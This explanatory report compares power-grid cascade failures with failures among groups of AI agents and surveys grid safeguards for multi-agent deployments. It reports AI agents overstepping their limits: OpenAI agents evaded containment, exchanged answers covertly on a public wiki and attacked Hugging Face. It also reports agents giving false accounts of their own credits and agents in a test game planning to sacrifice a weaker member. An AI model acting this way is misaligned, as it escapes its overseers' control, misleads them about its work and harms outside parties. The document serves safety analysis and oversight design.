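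Only the breakdowns between agents resemble an interaction failure, and only when each agent did its assigned job. If an agent did not pass on a fact that its instructions required it to share, the failure was that agent's alone. When instructions are vague, nobody can tell whether the agent did its job. This is a common difficulty with AI agents, whose instructions are usually written in ordinary language.

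### Two programs and a book about flies

Even unintelligent programs can drive each other to absurd results when deployed. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, and the higher price reached $23,698,655.93. Michael Eisen, a biologist whose laboratory wanted a copy, worked out the cause by watching the prices change. His account is in the AI Incident Database as *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

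Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, apparently to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, the other seller set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's. Eisen guessed that this seller did not own the book and would have to buy the cheaper copy to fill an order. Each daily cycle multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

That is about 27% growth a day. At that rate, a copy priced at $135 would take around 51 days to reach $23.7 million.

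With a product above 1, the loop fails the small-gain condition. Each program would have passed a test by itself, because against a competitor with a fixed price it would have set a sensible price and left it there. The failure appeared only when each program based its price on the other's. Keeping the product below 1 would not have been enough, because both prices would then have fallen towards zero.

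Assuming Eisen identified the rules correctly, both programs did what their owners had set them to do, which makes this an unusually clear example of an interaction failure. The owners could have prevented it by setting an upper limit on price, which neither program had. The episode did little harm. On April 19 one seller cut its price to $106.23, and the other's fell to $134.97 soon afterwards.

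Pricing software has probably raised prices at German petrol stations. In 2017, many stations adopted programs that adjusted prices using data such as competitors' prices and the weather. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% in markets with any competition. The programs had apparently learned not to undercut each other. If so, each program earned its owner more, as intended, at drivers' expense. The evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred collusion from the margins.

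### Amazon's cloud outage, October 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a larger failure that began late on October 19, 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of the same program together erased the network address of a major database service.

Software finds an online service by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numerical address. At AWS, one program regularly wrote new plans for which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, called Enactors, applied these plans. They ran independently in separate locations so that one could continue if another failed. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan in use. After applying it, the Enactor deleted any much older plans.

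The outage took five steps:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, found it newer than the plan in use, and started applying it. Unusual delays then slowed it down.
2. Meanwhile, the planning program produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor began deleting old plans.
4. The first Enactor reached the database's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
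5. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and the database's main address disappeared.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. They restored the address records in just over two and a half hours, but the effects lasted until the following afternoon.

Some of the later trouble resembled a grid cascade. The program that managed AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to renew its hold on all of them at once. There were so many that the renewals expired before it could finish, and it then queued more attempts and stopped making progress. Engineers had no set procedure for this. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

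Later still, automatic health checks removed working equipment from service because its network settings had not yet arrived. The equipment passed the next check and returned to service, then failed another check. This switching overloaded the checking system and set off more automatic removals, until engineers turned off automatic removal. Like the overload relays of 1965, the health checks were a safeguard for individual pieces of equipment, but they removed capacity that the rest of the system needed.

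AWS attributes the outage to a "latent defect", so by its own account this was a hidden failure. An unusual delay exposed it. The defect was in how the Enactors worked together. Each carried out its instructions, and testing one alone would not have revealed the problem, because it took a second one to delete the plan. This was an interaction failure when the programs are considered separately, but it was also a design fault in the address system as a whole. AWS owned every part, so unlike the utilities in 2011, it could have tested them together without anyone else's consent.

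### Incidents with AI agents in 2026

From May to early July 2026, OpenAI agents working on timed web-research tasks exchanged answers on public wikis, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Researchers found about 17,000 posts on one German software developers' wiki that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

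Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI agents also escaped the company's control in July and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In both incidents, agents got around restrictions meant to contain them.

Neither case meets the test for an interaction failure, because the agents went beyond what OpenAI had permitted. The wiki episode better fits Hammond and colleagues' category of collusion, since the agents cooperated in a way their developer did not want. The researchers who found the posts could not see the agents' private reasoning, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026), so they could not establish the agents' motives. The messages suggest that the agents shared answers to help them finish in the limited time they had.

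The number of agents still mattered. A lone agent would have achieved little by posting an answer, but thousands with the same incentive could build up a useful store. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that correlated failures of this sort make some flaws more dangerous. One agent that pursues rewards too eagerly in a particular setting may be a modest problem, but a large group of agents that all share this flaw can do much more damage there.

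The foundation also points out that a test of one agent might reveal the flaw but could not show how a group would develop. It found few tests of groups in the safety documents that developers publish with their models. The only examples were Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5.

The public record is too incomplete to show how common such incidents are. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, bases its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mainly on what developers have chosen to publish. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not notice. A record of misconduct, like the misoperation statistics for grids, is also likely to miss failures that arise purely from interaction.

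### A prediction about repair agents

Some engineers expect AI agents to cause outages while trying to fix faults. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal to let agents respond first when a company's software fails and call a person only if they cannot solve the problem. Hochstein thinks this will often work, but he predicts that agents will one day misjudge a complex fault and make it worse. The people who step in will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

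This is conjecture, and Hochstein gives no example of it. The AWS outage makes part of it believable, because engineers had to switch off an automatic response that was removing working equipment. An AI agent could try many more kinds of repair than a fixed health check. That might let it solve the problem sooner, but it would also make a bad repair harder for an engineer to recognise and undo.

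## How far does the comparison between grid devices and AI agents hold?

Some failures among AI agents resemble failures among relays, but that does not make the grid a reliable guide to AI. The comparison is strongest on how people approve the devices or agents and how these affect one another through a shared environment. It is weakest on motives, because AI agents have competed, deceived one another and looked for ways around their settings, which relays don't do.

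### What relays and agents have in common

Grid devices affect one another without exchanging messages because they connect to the same network. A disturbance in Atlanta can appear in frequency measurements in Albany, New York, as Brown (2018) notes in *Keeping the Lights On*. AI agents can similarly affect one another through shared files, databases, websites and prices. Software owners can sometimes avoid this by giving each agent its own copy of a document, but engineers cannot give each relay its own grid frequency. The comparison therefore fits best where agents cannot have separate copies, as with a market price or the live address of a database.

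Both also act on limited information. A relay measures conditions at one spot, and an agent works from its instructions and whatever its tools return. In *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) expect separate owners to deploy agents with different goals on the same roads and power grids, which would leave many agents knowing little about the others' plans. Unlike a relay, an agent can ask for more information, but only if it realises that something is missing.

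Relays and agents can both act before a person has time to review the decision. On a grid, physics determines how long operators have to respond, which was minutes in 2011 and seconds in 2025. An agent's owner can often choose how quickly it acts. For example, an agent that books freight could wait overnight for approval, though its owner would lose much of the benefit. The comparison therefore holds better for agents that trade or manage computer networks than for most agents that do office work.

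Grid devices and AI agents are most alike in how they are approved. Laboratories test one inverter of each type, and AI developers mostly test one model at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation found few tests of groups of agents in developers' safety documents. Grid operators do study large plants together with the surrounding network, but there seems to be no established equivalent for agents from different companies.

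### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers can simulate a grid before they build it because they know the equations for currents and voltages, but nobody has comparable equations for a group of language-model agents. The grid's advantage is smaller in practice, since planning studies predicted none of the major losses at inverter-based plants between 2016 and 2025. AI developers can also run the actual agents in a test environment, while grid planners often have only a manufacturer's approximate model.

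But agents may behave differently each time they face the same scenario. If a relay's logic is wrong for a particular scenario, one accurate simulation of it will reveal the error. If a group of agents fails on average in one of every 1,000 runs of a scenario, the chance of missing the failure in 1,000 runs is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 runs of that one scenario.

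Fixed logic makes a relay predictable, but the relay will act even when the reason for its setting no longer applies. In 2011 the S Line scheme tripped generators to relieve a transformer that was carrying only 38% of its normal rating. A capable agent might have checked the transformer first, but it might also have misread the situation or acted differently the next time. Replacing fixed rules with an agent's judgement would probably prevent some failures like this one and cause others that are harder to foresee.

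The grid is least useful as a precedent when AI agents have rival aims. Owners of grid equipment have commercial interests, but nearly all of them want the power to stay on, whereas AI agents may work for direct competitors. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) illustrate the danger with a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on return with a catch. Bariach and Law then ask how many boats will turn back next time. A relay gains nothing by ignoring its setting, but its owner is sometimes under similar pressure. For example, a data centre that disconnects at a brief voltage dip protects its own computers and leaves the rest of the grid with the imbalance.

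A grid operator can also refuse to connect a plant, whereas Bariach and Law describe agents as working in waters with "no harbourmaster". Their description fits the open internet, but within a single company's systems the owner decides which agents to run. Authority over grids is also incomplete. The devices that spread the 2011 blackout belonged to six organisations, and in November 2026 NERC was still seeking approval for its first standards on data centres.

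### Communicating, explaining and waiting

In some ways agents could be easier to coordinate than relays, because they can message each other. Agents managing the Virginia power line and the data centres could have compared the line's reclosing schedule with the data centres' dip counter and agreed on a longer pause between reclosing attempts. But messages can also spread mistakes, or help agents break rules, as OpenAI's agents did on public wikis.

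An agent can also give reasons for what it did, which would help investigators who now have to infer a device's logic from voltage recordings. Investigators would still have to check those reasons against other evidence, since agents in Emergence World gave false accounts of their own credits.

The ability to wait may be the most valuable of the three. A relay cannot leave a short circuit in place while somebody makes a phone call, but an agent that finds an unexpected file can often stop and ask about it. But an agent that locks a database record while it waits can hold up many others, and two agents that each wait for the other to finish will never finish, which programmers call deadlock. Among competitors, the agent that waits may lose, like the ninety boats.

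### Perrow's normal accidents

An older dispute about accidents centers on whether a system leaves time to wait. The sociologist Charles Perrow began working on the subject after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four things went wrong there, each of which operators could have handled easily by itself. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. Together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made the situation worse by following their training.

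Perrow traced such accidents to two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and people cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a process has little slack, and people cannot easily delay it, reorder its steps or improvise a substitute. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher.

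Nuclear plants have both properties, so Perrow thought that a serious accident would happen eventually, however hard people tried to prevent it. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, even if rare. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) compares them with dying, which each person does only once. He concluded that society should abandon, scale back or redesign the most dangerous systems of this kind.

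In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries hard to be safe and unexpected interactions still bring the system down. He excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima because he considers both preventable. The blackouts of 2003 and 2011 hardly qualify either, because both followed partly from preventable lapses, namely untrimmed trees in 2003 and automatic schemes that had not been studied in 2011. These blackouts are good evidence that complexity and tight coupling make mistakes more damaging, but not that the accidents were inevitable.

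Perrow's warning about safeguards fits the record better. According to the publisher's description of *Normal Accidents*, he argues that extra precautions add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident. The relay changes at Beck and the duplicate Enactors at AWS were both precautions that helped cause the failures there.

He also identified a dilemma that applies to teams of agents. Tight coupling favours central control, because events move fast and only the top of an organisation can see the whole system. But complexity favours local control, because the people closest to a small, strange failure are most likely to understand it. Perrow saw no clear solution short of extensive redesign, and he preferred a modular design with barriers that keep a failure in one module from spreading to the next. One advantage he gives is that engineers can then test modules independently, so he accepted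 testing parts one at a time, provided that designers had first loosened the links between them.

### High-reliability organisations

A rival group of researchers looked for organisations that do dangerous, complicated work almost without error. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts chose three: the power grid run by the California utility Pacific Gas & Electric, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Researchers in this tradition credit such organisations with shared safety goals, systematic learning, and duplicated staff and equipment. They also describe a culture in which people can act on their own within a clear chain of command, so that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

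In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) are unconvinced by the research on high-reliability organisations. One definition counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not, but they argue that almost any organisation still operating would meet it. They also argue that the systems studied were safe because they were loosely coupled. For example, air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing.

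This answer works well for aircraft but is less convincing for a grid, where a fault can affect distant equipment almost at once. Brown points out that grids have some slack, because one power plant can replace another when demand is low. A follower of Perrow would expect the coupling to tighten as demand rises, which could explain why the risk of a blackout stays higher at peak hours even though utilities bring in extra staff. A high-reliability theorist would instead say that the extra staff are inattentive or don't cooperate well enough. The 2011 blackout fits both accounts, since it happened on a hot afternoon of heavy demand and the operators had limited information about their neighbours' grids.

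### Leveson's account of safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects both schools' assumption that accidents begin with a failure. One example she uses with Dulac and Marais is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When the lander's legs unfolded during descent, they produced a spurious signal. The programmers had been told that such a signal would mean the lander had touched down, so the software shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed, although the legs and the software had both worked correctly. This is an interaction failure in the sense used for grids, whereas Perrow's examples usually start with several small breakdowns.

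Leveson and her colleagues distinguish safety, which is a property of the whole system, from reliability, which means that a part does what its specification requires. An engineer can establish that a valve is reliable by examining it, but cannot tell from the valve alone whether the plant is safe. However, the passivity requirements show that an analysis of the whole system can sometimes yield a rule for each part.

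Leveson and her colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because he treats redundancy as almost the only engineering remedy. Redundancy helps when parts fail at random, but not when they all do what their designers intended. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design, loosen the coupling or limit the damage. Measures that limit damage, such as lifeboats on a ship, are needed even if nobody has predicted the cause of the accident.

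Of the three accounts, Leveson's fits the 2011 blackout best, because most of the devices worked and a study of the whole system could have found the problem. It is harder to apply to agents on the open internet, because analyzing a whole system requires someone with enough access to study it and enough authority to change it.

### The optimistic reading of the grid

The same evidence could reassure readers about the grid. North America had about 30,000 transmission circuits above 100 kV in 2024, yet NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) lists only two Category 3 events (a class of major disturbance) unrelated to weather in the five years to 2024.

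| Year | Category 3 events unrelated to weather | Hours in which operators cut off customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 22 |
| 2021 | 0 | 71 |
| 2022 | 1 | 56.5 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0.4 |

The hours in the table cover cuts ordered by operators, so they don't measure how well relays worked. Weather causes far more outages than interactions between devices do, and NERC calls major weather events the greatest risk to reliability. In 2024, hurricanes Helene and Milton put more than 400 pieces of transmission equipment out of service, and over 4.7 million customers lost power. In May 2024, the grid stayed stable through the largest geomagnetic storm in more than two decades. NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (2025) reports that transmission outages were becoming shorter and less severe.

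Most protection devices act correctly, too. The misoperation rate in western North America is 4.3%, and WECC typically records fewer than one event a year in Category 2 or above. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6% for the Midwest region in 2024, its lowest in six years. NERC's *2023 State of Reliability* (2023) described misoperations as declining in number, rate and impact. In Texas, however, the rate rose from 4.6% in 2024 to 6.0% in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026).

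These rates suggest that the grid tolerates individual errors well. Suppose a disturbance involves ten protection operations, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Yet large cascades are rare, so the grid must usually absorb the error. Spare capacity, backup relays and the N-1 rule are probably much of the reason. A group of AI agents would have no such margin unless somebody designed one.

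The optimistic reading is right about ordinary days, but five years of data can't establish how often rare disasters happen. If a very large cascade occurred on average once every 20 years, any given five-year period would have a 78% chance of containing none. Brown makes a similar objection to a 2012 study by Mazur and Metcalfe, which compared three American grids and found no relationship between size and reliability, contrary to what Perrow's theory would suggest. The study's data ran only from 2007 to 2010, so it missed the blackouts of 2003 and 2011.

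Oak Ridge National Laboratory cites a finding that protection misoperations have worsened most cascading outages. But the risk of interaction failures can grow even while the misoperation rate is low, because the rate does not count them. The American Public Power Association reports that data centres twice cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW in 2025, and such cuts can happen without any utility relay misoperating. Texas RE noticed 12 smaller incidents in which large customers reduced their demand during disturbances, all too small to require a report. NERC's chief executive told Congress in March 2026 that the risk to reliability was still rising even though many operating measures looked strong (Robb, 2026).

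### Would AI have the same time to learn?

Grids became this reliable partly because engineers had decades of failures to study. Perrow thought that many industrial processes had started out complex and tightly coupled, and that experience had made them simpler and more loosely coupled. The learning was slow and sometimes went wrong, as it did at Beck. FERC did not approve the current standard on remedial action schemes until six years after the 2011 blackout. That delay was tolerable partly because grid equipment lasts long enough that a late rule could still apply to many of the same devices.

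AI developers replace their models much more often than utilities replace grid devices. By the time researchers publish a study of how one model behaves in a group, companies may be using its successor. The driving experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, for example, tested a model that is now old. If companies quickly give agents control over important systems, a serious failure could also happen before many small ones have.

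Software can produce small failures much faster than a grid can. A developer can run thousands of trials in a week, replay a recorded failure with one setting changed, and send a correction to every copy. Some lessons also remain useful after a model is replaced. The AWS outage, for example, happened because software acted on an outdated check, a mistake that could occur in almost any software.

Small failures are useful only if the right people hear about them. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia after a misunderstanding that involved a confusing map. Perrow recounts that United Airlines had already warned its own pilots about the hazard through an internal reporting programme, but TWA had no such programme. OpenAI's initial silence about the wiki posts suggests that AI companies could easily repeat this pattern.

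Near misses can also be misleading. After the Bhopal chemical leak killed thousands of people in India, the US government counted 17 releases at American plants over 20 years that could have been as deadly, according to *Accidents, Normal*. They were not, because another condition was missing, such as the wrong wind direction or people living nearby. A company could take a run of harmless agent failures as proof that its safeguards work when it has just been lucky.

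### Better agents or better surroundings?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Bariach and Law argue that aligning agents one at a time is not enough, because aligned agents may not behave well as a group and no real environment will contain only aligned agents. They want people to invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives around agents as in the agents themselves.

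Grids provide good evidence for the first reason, because devices that met their specifications have combined to cause harm, but they provide little evidence for the second. The fishing story illustrates only the second reason, and it partly supports the other side of the dispute, since there would have been no problem if all hundred captains had heeded the warning.

The opposing view is that better individual agents would remove most of the risk. In the version Li and colleagues reject, sufficiently advanced agents could learn to handle conflicts, adapt to changes and negotiate with one another. The best evidence for this view is that the main agent incidents of 2026 involved agents exceeding their permissions, which better-behaved agents would not have done. Bariach and Law themselves accept that safer agents probably make the whole environment safer. Li and colleagues reply that agents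 pursuing separate goals can still compete for resources, disrupt one another's plans and miss opportunities that would benefit them all.

Both sides could be right at different times. Suppose, for illustration, that misconduct by individual agents causes 90 incidents a year and interaction failures cause 10. If better training prevents nine-tenths of the misconduct, 19 incidents remain. The total has fallen by 81%, as supporters of the individual approach would expect, but more than half of the remaining incidents are interaction failures. If companies respond by deploying three times as many agents, misconduct triples to 27 incidents. If interaction failures grow with the number of pairs of agents, they increase about ninefold, to 90, bringing the total to 117, more than at the start. Nobody knows the real proportions or whether interaction failures would grow that fast, and the example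 ignores how serious each incident is.

Li and colleagues would let agents revise their goals and work out shared rules as they interact. In their simplest example, a rule discourages hoarding by subtracting a penalty from what an agent is trying to maximise:

new goal = original goal − α × amount hoarded

Here α sets the size of the penalty. The rules themselves would change with experience, and the paper represents this with an equation in which they always move towards a stable end point:

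dP/dt = −γ(P − P*)

P is the current rule, P* is the end point and γ is the speed of adjustment. If γ is positive and P* stays fixed, the gap between P and P* shrinks steadily. But the equation assumes, without showing, that the rules will settle. The two power companies that kept retraining their controllers also had a stable outcome available, but they kept overshooting it.

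## Which grid safeguards could be used for AI agents?

Most grid safeguards change a device's surroundings rather than the device itself, and someone needs the authority to impose them. AI agents from different companies often interact where nobody has that authority, so the choice of safeguards depends heavily on who, if anyone, controls the environment they share.

### Three levels of authority

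*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) classifies deployments of AI agents by this kind of authority. Researchers at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the framework for the Australian government. The framework's three tiers depend on the minimum governance that binds any two agents that interact.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can inspect, change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules, as in an online marketplace, but each controls only its own agents. Open environments have no common authority, so an agent may deal with another whose owner, purpose and model are unknown. Most large grids resemble the federated case.

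A company can easily misjudge its tier. A company that builds a refund agent for human customers controls the whole system only until a customer sends an AI agent to request a refund.

Applied to the grid's safeguards, the tiers give roughly this picture:

| Safeguard | One organisation | Several under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study before connection | Test the whole system | Joint test as a condition of entry | Test against simulated strangers |
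| Limits on each agent | Owner sets them | Rules can also cap the total | Owner can limit only its own agents |
| Staggering and random delays | Owner sets them | Platform can require them | Voluntary |
| Separation into islands | Owner can cut any link | Platform can suspend agents | Owner can only withdraw its own agents |
| Common event recording | One company log | Shared log with signed entries | Partial and voluntary |
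| Incident reporting | Internal rule | Condition of membership | Law, if authorities can find the owner |
| Review after a change | Owner controls every change | Members must give notice | Other agents change without notice |

Much of this concerns future deployments. When Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026, they had not yet seen a company deliberately connect agents across several business functions.

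### A study before connection

For AI agents, a connection study would be a joint test of the actual agents, with their real tools and permissions, before they get access to live systems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) already recommends testing such systems in stages.

Under the 2026 framework, testers start with a few agents and a small set of permitted actions in an isolated copy of the system, and add more as confidence grows. They also introduce faults on purpose, such as switching off one agent, delaying a reply, corrupting a message or making two tools give contradictory answers, and check whether the system contains the fault or amplifies it. These faults correspond to the list of contingencies in a grid study.

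In a marketplace, the agreed rules could require all members to test their agents together in a shared environment. A company without access to the others' agents can build stand-ins for them, but the test results are then only as accurate as its guesses about how those agents behave. Grid planners had the same problem with inaccurate models of inverters. In an open environment, a company can test only with stand-ins, which go out of date as the real agents change.

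The cost of testing agents in pairs rises quickly with the number of agents. Suppose a marketplace has 50 companies with one agent each, or 1,225 pairs. Running each pair 3,000 times in a single scenario, enough to catch most one-in-1,000 failures, would take about 3.7 million runs and cost about $1.8 million at an assumed 50 cents a run. Admitting one more agent would add 50 pairs and $75,000. These tests would still miss any failure that requires three agents.

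Researchers have run such tests in simulated towns and markets, and Reid and colleagues mention several projects to build shared test environments. No marketplace seems to require a joint test for entry yet.

### Testing the rules between agents

A joint test can also compare the rules that agents work under. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) kept the agents and their task the same and changed only one rule. In its game, three agents hold a total of 12 units of resources and must together contribute a set amount within three rounds. If they have not reached it by the end, all the remaining agents are eliminated. The rule that varied determines who, if anyone, is eliminated after an earlier round falls short. Elimination stands for something like throttling an agent or shutting it down.

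In one version, three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and must contribute 10 in total. All three can survive by contributing in the first round. If the rule eliminates the poorest agent, the richer two can instead contribute nothing, let the poorest be eliminated, and then contribute 10 of their 11 units. This saves the pair nothing, because the poorest agent could have contributed one of the 10. But an agent that contributes early while the others hold back may become the poorest itself.

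Chen ran 33,924 games, covering 228 combinations of resources and targets, five rules and seven models. Each group consisted of three copies of one model. The table shows the average percentage of agents eliminated under each rule.

| Model | Nobody until the end | A random agent | Agent chosen by vote | The poorest | The richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
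| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

Changing only the rule moved the figure by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. A company that had tested this rule on Gemini 3 Pro and then switched to Claude Haiku 4.5 would have seen the figure rise from 9% to 58%.

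Eliminating the poorest agent was never clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 combinations. Chen also compared the groups with a simulated group that cooperated but sometimes made random mistakes. All seven groups lost more agents than the simulated group when the poorest agent was eliminated, by 11 to 67 points, but fewer when the eliminated agent was chosen at random.

In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the agents eliminated the poorest member 81% of the time when the instructions stated that the poorest would be eliminated, and 22% of the time when Chen deleted that sentence but kept the mechanism. Deleting the sentence helped less in three-round games, where the rate was 87% with it and 65% without it, because the agents could see who had been eliminated first and work out the rule.

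Some of the agents' reasoning was ruthless and wrong. In a game where the agents held 0, 2 and 10 units and needed 12, one planned to hold back until it was the sole survivor and then contribute all 12 itself, even though no agent had more than 10.

Chen turns the method into a certification procedure:

1. Describe the deployment and fix the version of the model.
2. Run trials of those agents under each candidate rule.
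3. Reject any rule under which the group collapses, or sacrifices an exposed member, more often than a limit set beforehand.
4. Approve the remaining rules for this deployment only, with a list of remaining risks and things to monitor.
5. Repeat the trials after any change to the resources, model, prompt or rule.

The game is far simpler than real work. The agents couldn't send messages, no group mixed different models, and the standard prompt told each agent to survive and become the richest. When the prompt set a cooperative goal, GPT-5.1 eliminated the poorest agent less often, but still in 68% of games. Chen expects the procedure, but not the numbers, to carry over to real deployments, and gives no example of anyone using the procedure in one.

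### Limits on how strongly one agent may act

An owner can cap an agent's spending, its actions per minute, the tools it can use and the number of other agents it can start. Such caps are the most widely used grid safeguard and the easiest to copy, because they need nobody else's consent and work at all three tiers. Reid and colleagues found that companies usually give customer-facing agents narrow tasks and strict limits. These limits make agents less useful, since an agent that can only quote from a catalogue cannot solve an unusual problem.

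A limit on each agent does not set a fixed limit for the group. If 1,000 shopping agents may each spend $1,000, together they can put $1 million into one product in the same minute. The safe limit for each agent depends on how many agents there are, as it did for the voltage controllers that worked alone but not when three ran together. A marketplace can count its agents, but counting them on the open internet is difficult because one owner can register many identities. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

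Asking agents to show restraint is less reliable than a quota. Reid and colleagues cite a simulation in which groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a similar resource. With neutral instructions, the models usually depleted it quickly, although they could have sustained it. A company that restrains its own agents loses out to competitors that don't, so the quota has to be part of the shared rules.

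### Staggered thresholds and random delays

Random delays are already common in software. When a service fails, well-written programs wait a random time before retrying, so that their requests do not all arrive together. Chen's software did this when a model's provider returned an error. If 1,000 agents retry at random moments within 100 seconds, the service receives about 10 requests a second instead of 1,000 at once.

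Staggered thresholds could help when many agents follow the same rule. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which one insurer lowers its price slightly and many shopping agents switch to it. The insurer then raises its price, and the agents all move to the next cheapest insurer. If 10,000 agents each required a different minimum saving before switching, spread evenly between $0 and $100, a $5 price cut would move about 500 of them instead of all 10,000. Spreading the frequencies at which German solar systems disconnect is the same remedy.

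Few users would choose an agent with a $100 threshold, because it leaves them paying more. A marketplace could require a delay before each switch takes effect. This would give prices time to respond, but it would also slow down every legitimate switch.

Neither measure prevents every kind of instability. Controllers that overcorrect together can remain unstable even when their settings differ. A delay can make things worse if a controller then acts on old information, as a program did in Amazon's 2025 cloud outage, so an agent that waits should recheck conditions before it acts.

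### Separation into islands

For agents, separation means cutting the links between groups so that a failure in one group cannot spread to the rest. An owner can do this by blocking messages or withdrawing access to tools. A platform can suspend members or pause trading, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too fast.

The 2011 blackout shows the risk of separating without preparation. San Diego lost power because its island had too little generation. A group of agents that gets cut off likewise needs something safe to do on its own, such as finishing the current task and then stopping. A signal to shut down an agent also has to reach any agents it has started, because Reid and colleagues point out that those may otherwise keep running unnoticed.

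They also recommend hiding the exact trigger from participants so that agents cannot learn to stay just below it. This conflicts with the lesson from 2011, when San Diego's grid operators did not know how close they were to the separation threshold. One compromise would be to give the exact trigger to the people who test and supervise the system but prevent the agents from accessing it.

In an open environment, a failure can spread across several platforms, and no single operator can stop them all. An operator that halted a shared service might also be liable for the interruption. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has yet brought the operators together to settle this.

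### Common records and incident reports

A shared log would serve the same purpose for AI agents as high-speed recorders serve on a grid. It should record which agent acted, for whom, on what information and when, using synchronized clocks. Companies can already do this for their own agents. In a log shared between companies, each could sign its entries cryptographically so that the others could detect later changes. A signature commits the company to its version of events but does not prove that version is true.

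Recording where information came from also helps. In mid-2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment with models from several developers, were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude agent looking for the list created an empty file named after it, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label showing who had created the file and from what source could have exposed the mistake sooner.

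The main drawback of sharing logs is the loss of confidentiality, because a log of negotiations contains prices, customer data and bargaining tactics. Open environments also lack a widely trusted body to issue identities, so it may not be possible to trace a log entry to the agent's owner.

Incident reports spread the lessons further. Public databases contain mostly failures that became public anyway, and Reid and colleagues think companies' fear for their reputation keeps the subtler ones hidden. A marketplace could make reporting a condition of membership, and a government could require it by law. Any such rule should require a report after any harm or near miss, even if no agent malfunctioned. Otherwise, companies whose agents all worked as specified would have nothing to report, just as relays that worked as set never appear in misoperation statistics when their interaction causes a failure.

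### A new review after each change

For an AI agent, a new model, prompt, tool or permission could call for a new review. Such changes can easily come faster than reviews. If a system has 20 agents and each changes once a month, that makes 240 changes a year, nearly one every working day. If a joint test takes three days, the system in service will almost never match the one that engineers tested.

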